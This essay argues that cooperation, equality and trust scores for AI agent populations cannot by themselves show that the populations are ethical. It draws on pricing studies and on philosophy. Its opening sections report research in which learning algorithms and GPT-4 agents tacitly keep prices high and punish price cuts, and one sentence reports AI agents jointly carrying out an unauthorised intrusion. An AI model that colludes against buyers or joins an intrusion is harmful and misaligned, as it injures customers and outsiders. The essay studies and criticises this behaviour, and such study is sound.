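Suppose four companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they sell *Q* units in total, the price is *p* = 20 − *Q*. When the companies compete, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls to zero. Buyers then take 20 units, and their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, is 20 × 20 / 2 = 200.

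If the companies cooperate, they choose the quantity that maximises their joint profit, *Q* × (20 − *Q*). Together they sell 10 units at a price of 10 and make a profit of 100, or 25 each. The buyers' surplus falls to 10 × 10 / 2 = 50.

| | Competition | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperation among sellers | 0% | 100% |
| Sellers' total profit | 0 | 100 |
| Gini index among sellers | Undefined | 0 |
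| Buyers' surplus | 200 | 50 |
| Total welfare | 200 | 150 |

Buyers lose 150, of which 100 goes to the sellers and 50 benefits nobody. Yet the sellers get perfect scores for cooperation and equality, and their collective return is the highest possible.

The example also fits the definition of a social dilemma. A seller that charged 9.99 while the others charged 10 would take the whole market and earn almost 100 instead of 25. If all four kept undercutting each other, they would soon earn nothing. Keeping the price at 10 is therefore cooperation in the usual technical sense, and a researcher who studied only the four sellers would have no reason to call it anything else.

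### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Software can learn to do this without instructions to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning algorithms in charge of prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and could remember only the prices from the previous period. It kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updated the relevant entry after every choice:

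new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* determines how much future profit matters. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and gradually switched to those that had worked best. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what the sellers would earn as a monopoly. With two sellers, average profit was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In their main example, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

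High prices alone do not prove collusion, because algorithms that learn badly might also charge too much. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, then both returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. When the algorithms had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

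Calvano and colleagues describe the end of the punishment as a "return to cooperation". The algorithms reward partners who cooperate, punish those who defect and then forgive them, much like the strategies people often admire in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They would probably also score well on a metric for reciprocity or forgiveness.

These algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which made it doubtful that companies would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models do not need this long training. In their experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival companies over 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to use in later periods. The copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that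 they should collude.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profit, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A company could therefore make its customers worse off with a sentence that few people would find suspicious.

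The models' written plans suggest one reason. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by a similar amount. This is better evidence than the plans alone, which might not have affected the models' choices. However, the researchers also erased the models' other notes at the same time.

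The evidence that the language models punish price cuts is weaker than it is for the simpler algorithms. When a competitor's price was 1 unit lower, a model's price in the next period was about 0.10 lower under the first set of instructions and 0.02 lower under the second. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design.

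In the August 2026 version of their study, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that decide how much of each of several products to supply also "display cooperative behavior and divide up the market". All these markets are simplified simulations, so the figures do not measure how much real customers lose. The simulations do show that cooperation among agents can develop together with harm to others, even if no one intended either.

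Cooperation can also harm outsiders more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of AI agents jointly took part in an unauthorised intrusion in July 2026.

### A morality score based on cooperative moves

One response is to put agents in situations where cooperating is clearly the right thing to do. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models this way, using the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions, which were about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting users' privacy and making an environmentally safe product.

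In the prisoner's dilemma about the environment, two companies sell a household cleaner that they advertise as safe. In a month when 88 customers want to buy it, each company gets 44 if both use the safe formula. If only one switches to a cheaper, harmful formula, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both switch, journalists find out and each company gets 30.

A model's "morality score" in this game is the share of rounds in which it cooperates by using the safe formula. In the public goods game, the score is the average share of its money that the model contributes. The table shows the scores of five models, averaged over both games and over partners that always cooperated or always defected.

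| Model | Neutral version (%) | Moral versions (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

All nine models cooperated more when the scenario had moral content, but none did so consistently. The researchers computed the same score for the neutral version, so readers can separate a model's general tendency to cooperate from its response to the moral context. GPT-4o-mini has the highest score, but the context changed GPT-4o's behaviour more. Rewording the instructions made little difference in the cases they checked, which suggests that the scores do not depend on exact wording.

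The score therefore provides some evidence of whether a model will follow a stated norm when doing so lowers its own payoff. GPT-4o's average payoff fell sharply, from 79.8% in the neutral version to 32.3% in the moral ones, on a scale from the worst available payoff (0%) to the best (100%). In rounds where a low payoff would have bankrupted it, it survived 53.9% of the time in the moral versions and 100% of the time in the neutral one.

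But whether a high score reflects ethical behavior depends on the scenario. Suppose the two companies face the same payoffs, but cooperating now means keeping to a secretly agreed price and defecting means undercutting it. A model that cooperated in every round would still score 100%, even though it was fixing prices. Backmann and colleagues avoid this problem by designing scenarios in which cooperation is the ethical choice. Anyone who applied the score to a new situation would first have to establish that cooperation is the ethical choice there too.

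Even in Backmann and colleagues' scenarios, the highest score may not indicate the best conduct. A model that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move would score 100% over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates and 10% with one that always defects, for an average of 55%. Backmann and colleagues ask whether a partner's breach of contract justifies breaking it in return, but their score rates any such retaliation as less moral than continuing to cooperate. That seems too strict for a contract between two companies, though it is more reasonable when retaliation means polluting a river that other people use.

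The score also weights every defection equally, whoever it harms. The victim is the other player in the contract scenario, but someone outside the game in the privacy and environmental scenarios. Most models were most cooperative in the contract scenario and least cooperative in the privacy one, so they were least reliable where the people at risk had no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models may simply treat business partners better than competitors, and do not take any of the behaviour as evidence of "genuine moral reasoning or intent".

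### How far counting everyone helps

A defender of cooperation metrics can reply that the price-fixing example shows only that the researcher drew the boundary in the wrong place and should have counted everybody affected. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Price-fixing no longer fits this definition once "everyone" includes the buyers, because it makes them worse off.

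This is a good reply, and in the example it works for total welfare, which falls from 200 to 150. It doesn't work for the cooperation rate, because the buyers don't choose between cooperating and defecting, so the assessment can include them only by measuring what happens to them.

Counting everyone can also make other metrics less reliable. The next table includes the buyers, all assumed to be alike, in the equality score and the minimum. It compares a market of four buyers with a market of a hundred that has the same total demand.

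| | Competition | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Equality with 4 buyers | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Minimum with 4 buyers | 0 | 12.5 |
| Equality with 100 buyers | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Minimum with 100 buyers | 0 | 0.5 |

With four buyers, price-fixing raises the equality score, because competition leaves the sellers with no profit while each buyer gains 50. With a hundred buyers, it lowers the score sharply. Price-fixing raises the minimum gain in both markets. But we can tell little about how well off anyone is from their gain in one market. The sellers could be rich companies and the buyers could be patients who need a drug. A useful comparison would have to count both groups and consider their circumstances outside the market.

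Total welfare avoids this problem but can change little even when buyers lose a lot to sellers. Suppose the four sellers' profit rose 56% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the average that Calvano and colleagues found for four algorithms in a rather different market. The price would be about 3.37, and total welfare would fall by 3%, from 200 to about 194. Buyers would lose about 62, or 31% of their surplus, and most of that would go to the sellers.

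A wider boundary would not have prevented the mistake in Harvest either, because the population already included the agent that gathered nothing, and the total already included its zero. Perolat and colleagues also counted every agent, including those that others had driven away from the apples. In these cases, examining what happened to each agent and why was more useful.

Deciding who is affected can be difficult too. Suppose four fishing companies agree to halve their catch. Prices go up and this year's customers lose, just as they would if the companies had formed a cartel to raise profits. But if the fish would otherwise have died out, the agreement might leave future customers much better off. An assessor who wants to count everyone has to include those future customers, predict what they will gain, and decide how much loss to people today that gain can justify.

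## Testing the step from the number to a moral conclusion

Suppose that every score for the invented society is accurate. Its designers still have to get from the scores to the verdict that the society is ethical. As they present it, their argument has a single premise:

1. This population scores 0.95 for equality, 4.6 out of 5 for trust and 90% for cooperation.
2. Therefore, this population is ethical.

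The conclusion doesn't follow, because nothing in the premise connects scores with ethics. The designers need a second premise to make the connection, and it differs with each of the three readings:

- **Identity:** being ethical consists in scoring at least this high.
- **Component:** equal shares, trust and cooperation are among the things that make a population ethical.
- **Evidence:** populations that score this high are more likely to be ethical than populations that don't.

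The last two premises support only weaker conclusions. The designers can use the component premise to conclude that their population is good in some respects, and the evidence premise to conclude that it is more likely to be ethical than they previously had reason to think.

Researchers could defend a premise linking the scores to a moral conclusion in four ways. They could define "ethical" as "high-scoring", but then the conclusion only repeats the scores and will mislead anyone who takes the word in its ordinary sense. They could appeal to a moral theory, such as egalitarianism, and defend that theory. If they have some other way to recognise an ethical population, they could collect evidence that high-scoring populations are usually ethical. Or they could claim to have discovered what being ethical is, much as chemists discovered what water is. This last claim is the most ambitious, and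 it faces two famous objections.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

In 1740, David Hume complained that moral philosophers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (Curry, 2006) discusses a modern example. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that our genes came from a common pool and will return to it, so we ought not to do anything that endangers the pool. The philosopher Peter Singer objected that this argument is invalid as it stands. Wilson needed the premise that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes, and he had neither stated nor defended it. The designers' argument also needs a moral premise that they have neither stated nor defended.

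Hume's point means that the designers must state their linking premise and defend it, but does not settle whether they can. Facts can still be relevant to morality, since the argument becomes valid once somebody adds the premise. The identity reading could also still be correct. "This glass contains H₂O, therefore it contains water" lacks a premise too, but anyone who knows some chemistry can supply it.

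Hume thought that such premises come from our desires. In Curry's illustration, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, then you ought to punish Derek. The designers could complete their argument the same way by saying they want agents to share food equally and these agents do. But then the verdict would depend on what the designers want. Someone who cares more about the villagers whose food the agents may be eating could accept every score and still reject the verdict.

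### Moore's open question

The other objection comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the version philosophers now usually discuss. "Given that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" is a closed question, because anyone who understands it knows the answer. "Given that this is pleasant, is it good?" is open, because someone can understand it perfectly and still have doubts. Moore thought the question would stay open if "pleasant" were replaced with any other natural property (roughly, one that science can investigate), and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

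The test works well against metrics. Even for someone who knows exactly how to calculate a Gini index, it is an open question whether a population with an equality score of 0.95 is ethical. "Ethical" therefore does not seem to mean "scores at least 0.95".

Defenders of moral definitions have two traditional replies to Moore. William Frankena objected that Moore begs the question, because someone who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will find the question about pleasure closed. Others point out that a correct definition need not be obvious, so a question can seem open until we have thought about it enough. Both replies may protect a subtle definition of goodness, but it is hard to believe that analysing the meaning of "ethical" would lead us to a Gini index.

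In the most influential reply, reductionists give up the claim that moral and scientific words share a meaning. In 1700, people knew what "water" meant, but they could not have learned that water is H₂O by reflecting on the word. "Is this H₂O also water?" would have been an open question, although the two are the same substance. Two concepts can therefore pick out one property. *Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood, 2013) describes reductionism as the view that moral facts are identical to facts of another kind. If the comparison with water holds, reductionists can believe this without the claim about meaning.

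The reply shows only that an identity is possible. Defenders of the Gini index, total return and the cooperation rate could all give the same reply, and at most one of them could be right, because the three measures rank populations differently. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because this composition explains much of water's behavior, including why it splits into hydrogen and oxygen. A defender of a metric would need comparable evidence.

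Moore's argument may also have a core that the comparison with water does not answer, because nobody expects the word "water" to guide action as ethical words do. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), the argument's most influential defenders now stress how hard it is for naturalists to explain the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Someone who decides that an action is wrong normally takes this as a reason not to do it, but learning that the action would raise a Gini index gives them such a reason only if inequality matters to them or ought to.

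Some naturalists respond by accepting that moral facts typically give people reasons but do not have to. Mark Schroeder instead holds that, roughly, a person has a reason to do something if it would help satisfy one of their desires, which makes reasons part of the natural world. On either view, a high score does not automatically give anyone a reason to produce more populations like this one.

### What naturalists think goodness is

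Moral naturalists believe that moral facts exist, are natural facts, and do not depend on anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this one of the most popular views in metaethics. It gives defenders of metrics some support, because if goodness is part of the natural world, researchers may be able to measure it. Whether existing metrics already measure it depends on which natural property goodness is.

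Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, argues that facts about what is valuable or right can help to explain what people believe and do. He holds that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want it. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels terrible but does not realise that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so they are good for him whatever he currently wants. Railton's moral standard counts everyone's interests equally. He thinks it helps to explain what happens in societies, since a society that neglects some people's interests may be more prone to revolution.

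Total return comes closest to Railton's standard, because he adds up interests and favours the largest sum. On this view, equality, trust and cooperation matter only if they serve those interests. Even total return meets the standard only if it covers everyone affected and each return measures what is good for the agent. A metric that counts how often agents get what they choose would record a success if Lonnie ordered coffee. A simple foraging program may have no interests that better information could reveal.

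Richard Boyd compares goodness with health. Health is a complex state of the body, and no single visible feature makes someone healthy. It has typical causes, such as food, and typical effects, such as energy and long life, and we recognise it by its signs. Boyd thinks goodness is similar, in that honesty and pleasure contribute to it and it tends to produce human flourishing and political peace.

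This is a good reason to measure trust and cooperation, which could well be signs of a good society. But a sign can have other causes, as rosy cheeks can come from a fever as well as from good health. Boyd's comparison therefore supports the evidence reading much better than the identity reading. It also suggests that good populations may differ widely in their scores, just as a healthy alien could have a body unlike ours. For example, a loving family may divide its money very unequally, spending most of it on one sick child.

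Boyd and the other "Cornell realists" also hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. This theory might seem to help the designers. If researchers in one laboratory call populations ethical when, and only when, cooperation is high, perhaps their word "ethical" refers to high cooperation.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised an influential objection to this theory, which we can adapt to laboratories. Suppose that a second laboratory's use of "ethical" depends on equality. Both laboratories examine a population that is cooperative but very unequal, and only the first calls it ethical. According to the theory, they mean different properties and can both be right. Yet they seem to disagree about whether the population is ethical. Philosophers still dispute how much this objection proves, but a laboratory can hardly settle a moral question by regularly using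 "ethical" in a certain way.

Frank Jackson's moral functionalism starts from ordinary beliefs about morality. We collect the platitudes about goodness, rightness, virtue and so on, and replace each moral word with a variable. The result describes a network of roles, and we investigate which natural properties fill them. The platitudes come from what Jackson calls mature folk morality, the views people would hold after removing inconsistencies and talking through their disagreements, rather than from current opinion.

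Platitudes about an ethical society might include that it does not enslave people, that it does not rob its neighbours and that its members have good reason to support it. High cooperation does not fill the role these platitudes describe, because slaveholders can cooperate closely with one another, though some much richer property might. Jackson's theory allows that a short formula could capture mature folk morality, which could turn out to be simple. But a defender of such a formula would have to show that people's considered views are converging on it, and Jackson concedes that they may never converge on anything.

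### Morality as cooperation

Theories that explain morality through cooperation might better support cooperation metrics. The philosopher David Copp, for example, argues that to be good just is to be conducive to social cooperation.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, defend the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They examined ethnographic records of 60 societies. Every moral judgement of these behaviours in the records was positive, and most of the behaviours appeared as moral values in most of the societies.

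This is evidence about what people consider good. A popular ProSocial World article on the theory (2018) adds that everyone agrees that cooperating is right. Even if everyone does agree, their agreement shows that cooperating is right only on the assumption that whatever everyone considers right is right. Curry's earlier paper lists substituting explanation for justification as one of eight alleged mistakes that people call "the naturalistic fallacy".

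That paper also suggests that Curry would not support the identity reading. Curry follows Hume in comparing moral values to colours, which we project onto the world rather than find in objects. On this view, the goodness of a cooperative population comes from the feelings of those who judge it, so it cannot be identical to anything in the population's scores.

The theory also differs from an equality score in how it treats fairness. Curry and colleagues describe one way to settle disputes over divisible resources as splitting them in proportion to bargaining power. If one agent has three times as much power as another, they would divide 40 units of food into 30 and 10. Under the theory, this is a cooperative solution, but its equality score is 0.75, compared with 1 for an equal split. Respect for prior possession can preserve even larger inequalities.

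A cooperation rate fits the theory no better. Curry and colleagues explain that people condemn thieves who loyally help one another rob a bank because this comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, and admire a whistle-blower for the opposite reason. The criterion in every case is "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" Applying it means comparing the cooperation within a group with the cooperation that the group enables or destroys elsewhere, and the thieves' cooperation rate measures only the cooperation among themselves.

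In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) make a claim about moral truth, not just about what people consider good. They argue that moral thinking evolved partly to track facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. On their view, a moral truth is a rule that belongs to a near-optimal set of norms, meaning a set that would generate large and "appropriately distributed" gains from cooperation if people adopted it. "Do not be cruel" is probably such a rule. People accept it partly because it is true, in the sense that if human cooperation had depended on cruelty, they would have developed a different attitude to it.

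This is the strongest support any of these theories gives to cooperation metrics, but the property it describes involves much more than a cooperation rate. The rate measures how often agents cooperated under the norms they had. To find out whether those norms were good, researchers would have to compare them with alternatives and examine how large the gains were and who received them. Kremer-Herman and colleagues came closer by comparing simulated societies that followed different moral rules.

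A population can also coordinate successfully on bad norms. Sterelny and Fraser imagine a community that forbids social contact between men and women. Each member has a reason to comply, because others would find a rule-breaker strange and unpredictable. But the rule may still reduce what the members could gain together. A compliance rate near 100% would not show that the rule was good.

Sterelny and Fraser prefer to compare the relation between moral norms and facts about cooperation to that between mind and brain, rather than to the identity of water and H₂O, which they consider a misleading model in most respects. How a person's brain works limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to them, but we cannot match each belief with a piece of brain, and several descriptions may be equally legitimate. Similarly, Sterelny and Fraser do not expect to match each norm with a particular fact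 about cooperation. They claim only a partial vindication of moral thinking, like that of ancient astronomy, which guided navigators reliably despite its mistaken theories.

Sterelny and Fraser's account is harder to apply to artificial agents, because it connects fairness with stability. People resent bad treatment and may stop cooperating, so a stable arrangement has to be fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to continue. But a designer can program agents to cooperate whatever they receive, and their cooperation would then be stable however unfairly they divided the gains. Even among people, "almost everyone" could exclude a small group too weak to disrupt the arrangement. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that the gains in these cases are not appropriately distributed, but they would then need an account of appropriate distribution that does not rest on stability alone.

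### Supervenience, and why it does not rescue the metric

Most philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the natural, even when they disagree about what goodness is. This means that two possible worlds with the same natural facts cannot differ morally. If one act of killing is murder and another is not, something else about them must differ too, such as the killer's intention.

Jackson uses supervenience to argue that moral properties are natural. Applied to populations, his argument starts with a complete natural description of every possible ethical population, labelled *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on. By supervenience, any population that fits one of these descriptions must be ethical, and every ethical population fits one. So in every possible case, the ethical populations are exactly those that fit *N*₁ or *N*₂ or …. Jackson holds that properties which necessarily apply to the same things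 are the same property, so being ethical is the same property as fitting one of the descriptions.

Critics also doubt the argument's other two assumptions, that an endless list of alternatives is a genuine natural property and that properties are identical whenever they necessarily go together. Against the second, they point out that having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties of a triangle. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support any particular metric, because we would have to know which populations are ethical before we could write the list.

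A score need not settle the moral facts, even though they depend on natural ones. Jackson's example of baldness shows why. Whether someone is bald depends entirely on how hair is distributed on their head, and so does the number of hairs. Yet two people could each have 20,000 hairs, one with a thin covering all over and the other with a thick fringe around a bare crown. Only the second is clearly bald, so the number of hairs does not settle who is bald.

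The same argument applies to any metric. Let *M*(*h*) be the score of a population with history *h*, and let *V*(*h*) be the correct moral verdict, either "ethical" or "not ethical". If the score settled the verdict, there would be a function *F* such that, for every possible history:

*V*(*h*) = *F*(*M*(*h*))

Now suppose that two histories, *h*₁ and *h*₂, have the same score *m* but different verdicts. Then:

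*V*(*h*₁) = *F*(*m*) = *V*(*h*₂)

This contradicts the assumption that the verdicts differ, so no such function exists. The proof holds whether *F* is a pass mark, a curve or a complicated computer program. It also holds if *m* is a list of several scores, provided the two histories match on all of them, so adding a metric helps only when it distinguishes populations that differ morally.

Metrics usually discard a great deal of information. If each of a hundred agents has one chance to help, exactly 90 of them can do so in about 17 trillion different ways, all of which produce a cooperation rate of 90%. This alone does not refute the identity reading, because the differences might not matter morally. A utilitarian, for example, thinks that two histories with the same total welfare are equally good, however else they differ. The critic therefore has to find two populations with the same score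 that differ in some morally relevant way, and persuade the defender that the difference affects the verdict.

Supervenience also concerns whole worlds, while researchers record only part of one. Suppose designers run the same program twice and get identical histories. In the first run the food exists only in the simulation, while in the second each unit of food represents medicine that the program is diverting from a real hospital. Even a complete record of the simulation's states and actions would not settle whether either run was ethical, because the relevant difference lies outside the model.

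Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine, reject supervenience. They think the basic moral principles could have been different even if all the natural facts had stayed the same. If they are right, that does not help the identity reading, because even a complete natural description would not settle the moral facts.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Researchers call a population fair, trustworthy or cooperative, but rarely "good". "Fair" and "trustworthy" seem to both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", and courage and cruelty are common examples. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", convey little about what a thing is like.

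John McDowell argued that we may be unable to separate the description from the evaluation. Someone who did not understand why people admire courage might learn a list of brave acts and still fail to recognise the next one, because without that understanding they might not see anything the acts had in common.

A researcher who measures trustworthiness by the share of promises kept will give a lower score to someone who misses a lunch appointment to save a drowning child, although this gives us no reason to trust them less. The researcher can add exceptions for emergencies and for promises made under threat. Each exception may improve the index, but the researcher has to understand what is valuable about trustworthiness to know which exceptions to add.

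In a footnote about cruelty, Sterelny and Fraser consider replacing "cruel" with the more descriptive phrase "taking pleasure in the pain of others". We can imagine a successful set of norms that permits such pleasure, because enjoying the punishment of bullies and freeloaders might motivate people to punish them. The descriptive phrase covers some conduct that we might not call cruel.

Some philosophers reject McDowell's conclusion and think that "cruel" combines an ordinary description with a separate expression of disapproval, in which case an index might capture the description. Supervenience also implies that fair and unfair cases always differ in some natural way, even if the difference is too complicated to write down. Thick concepts therefore do not rule out a perfect index of fairness, but they give us reason to expect that a short formula such as the Gini index will go wrong in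 cases its designers did not foresee, and that noticing the mistake will take moral judgement.

### How contractualists and expressivists would use the scores

Contractualists think that morality depends on principles people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. This test considers each individual's complaint, so a large total for the group is not enough by itself to justify the outcome to the person who fared worst.

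The minimum return is therefore more useful to a contractualist than the total, because it points to someone who may have a strong complaint. But the strength of the complaint depends on the alternatives. Suppose the worst-off of four agents gets 4 units. That agent can reasonably reject the current rule if another would give everyone 10, but the complaint is much weaker if every other rule would leave somebody with 2. A contractualist would want to know what each person would get under the available rules, as well as what they had done and agreed to.

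Actual acceptance would not be enough either, because designers can program agents to accept any rule, and a high rate of cooperation might reflect only that programming. If the agents have no interests, the objections that count come from the people the system affects.

Expressivists think that moral language primarily expresses attitudes that guide action, such as approval or commitment to a standard. On their view, Moore's questions seem open because two researchers can agree on every score and still disagree about whether to approve of the population, and more measurement need not resolve that disagreement. To expressivists, someone who insists that being ethical simply is scoring high has adopted the score as their standard rather than made a discovery, and others can ask whether they should have.

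The formal argument still applies to such a standard. A researcher who approves of sharing one's own food equally, but disapproves of sharing stolen food equally, cannot consistently base approval on the equality score alone. An expressivist can still find the score useful, because anyone who already cares about equality needs to know how equal the shares are.

### What remains of the component and evidence readings

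Hume's argument does not refute the identity reading, and the comparison with water answers most of Moore's. The reading is false, however, if two cases with the same score really do differ in whether they are ethical. A defender could instead identify being ethical with one of the richer properties that naturalists describe, but the published metrics do not measure those properties.

The component reading is less vulnerable to these objections. Its defenders do not claim that a score and a moral property are identical, so an open question does not count against them. Nor does a same-score pair, since the two populations may differ in some other component. To satisfy Hume, they still need a moral premise, such as the claim that equal shares are good in themselves. Someone who accepts this claim can treat an equality score as a direct measure of a component. Many people would say instead that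 fairness matters, and that equal shares are fair only in some circumstances. For them, the component is fairness, and equal shares are only evidence of it.

None of these arguments refutes the evidence reading, because a score can make a verdict more or less likely even when the score alone doesn't determine it. Defenders of this reading still need a way to recognise ethical populations without relying on the score.

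## Finding what the metrics leave out

A same-score pair is two populations that have the same value on a metric but differ in a morally relevant way. Constructing such pairs is a practical way to find out what a metric omits, and it does not require another simulation. An evaluator starts with a population that scores well, changes one feature that might matter morally while keeping the score fixed, and asks whether the verdict on the population should change.

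If two populations have the same score on a metric but should be judged differently on ethical grounds, the identity reading is false for that metric, and defenders of the component reading need another component to explain the difference. A single pair like this does not refute the evidence reading, which allows for exceptions.

The test works only if the critic changes one thing at a time. A critic who compares a contented village with a prison camp can't tell which of their many differences affected the verdict.

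### Motives

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because it is good for business. Kant thinks the merchant's conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because moral worth depends on the principle a person acts on, not on the effects. Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would prefer to cheat them but is honest solely out of duty.

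To apply this contrast to populations, imagine two markets, each with a hundred shopkeepers who always give correct change. In the profit market they do it to keep their customers, and in the duty market they do it because they think cheating is wrong. Both markets score 100% for honesty.

One of Kant's reasons for preferring the duty market should appeal even to people who reject his theory. He says that good conduct with the wrong basis is "only contingent and precarious", since the same basis will also produce bad conduct. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, self-interested agents have reason to cooperate only while another round is likely enough. If the chance of another round falls from 50% to 20%, always cooperating with a partner who punishes defection permanently earns them 3.75 points on average, while always defecting earns 4.25, so only agents committed to cooperation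 continue to cooperate.

Researchers can therefore distinguish some populations by changing the incentives, but this shows how agents are disposed to behave, not why. An agent might keep cooperating out of duty or habit, or because its program contains no instruction to defect. Kant denies true moral worth even to people who help others because they enjoy it. That standard is harder to accept for groups, since a village does not seem less ethical because its members like helping one another.

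Software agents may not have motives. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) sets motives aside and counts an agent as ethical if it behaves in a way we would consider ethical in a human. He argues that we need ethical agents now and that only this weak kind is currently feasible. On his account, the designer, rather than the agent, chooses the rules and acts for the sake of the moral law. Kant's contrast might then apply to companies that build trading agents. One company could make its agents honest because it thinks cheating is wrong, and another because honest agents sell better. If the agents are identical, the difference in motive affects only how we judge the companies.

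### History and rights

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, criticises "current time-slice principles", which judge a distribution only by who has what at a given moment. He thinks justice depends on how people came to have what they have. His theory has principles for acquiring things that nobody owns, for transferring property by means such as exchange and gift, and for rectifying past injustice.

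Suppose that in each of two villages, four foragers gather 16, 8, 8 and 8 units of food. In the gift village, the best-off forager gives 2 units to each of the others. In the theft village, each of the others takes 2 units while the best-off forager is asleep. Everyone ends up with 10 units in both villages, so the Gini index, the total and the minimum are the same.

Recording what everyone has at every moment would not distinguish the two villages, because holdings change from 16, 8, 8 and 8 to 10 each in both. Nozick makes this point about principles that consider a sequence of distributions. The sequence may reflect the relevant facts, but nobody can recover them from it. The thieves also cannot defend themselves by pointing out that the victim could have given them the food, because what matters is whether the victim did.

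An unequal distribution can also arise without wrongdoing. In Nozick's example, society starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who receives $250,000 and becomes richer than anyone else. Nozick asks how this could be unjust, when everyone chose to spend money they were entitled to. In a smaller version, a hundred agents have 10 units each, and 99 of them each give one unit to the hundredth, a storyteller. The equality score falls from 1 to about 0.90, and it would fall by the same amount if the storyteller had stolen the units.

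An egalitarian can reply that people's entitlement to their shares may have limits, so that nobody becomes rich enough to control the others. But egalitarians can also care about how people came to have their shares. Nozick describes a socialist who believes that workers are entitled to what they produce. If the owners and workers have each other's rightful shares, this socialist will still object, even if the distribution has the right shape.

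Schmidtz (2012) agrees in *Nozick* that time-slice principles have a major problem, but argues that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles. A patterned principle ties people's shares to something such as merit or need. Researchers could, for example, measure how closely each agent's share matches the work it did, which would take account of history without committing them to Nozick's view of property.

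### Separate persons

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls says the most natural route to utilitarianism is to apply this reasoning to a whole society, so that larger gains to some people can make up for losses to others. He objects that this treats many people as if they were one: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

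Two groups can have the same total return even when one of them leaves a member worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben farm together. If they split the work and the harvest equally, each loses 5 units by planting in spring and gains 15 by harvesting in autumn, so each ends up 10 units better off. If Ana does all the planting and Ben does all the harvesting, Ana loses 10 units and Ben gains 30. In both cases the total is −10 in spring and 30 in autumn. Similarly, in the Cleanup game, the groups with the highest totals always included at least one agent with a return of zero or less.

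Rawls also explains that a utilitarian would want societies to depart from rules that protect individuals only in exceptional circumstances, because these rules are so useful for increasing the total. In principle, though, a larger gain to Ben can make up for Ana's loss. The classical utilitarian prefers the more equal distribution only to break ties. Both farms total 20, so the utilitarian would choose the shared farm, but would choose the one-sided farm if Ben could harvest one more unit there.

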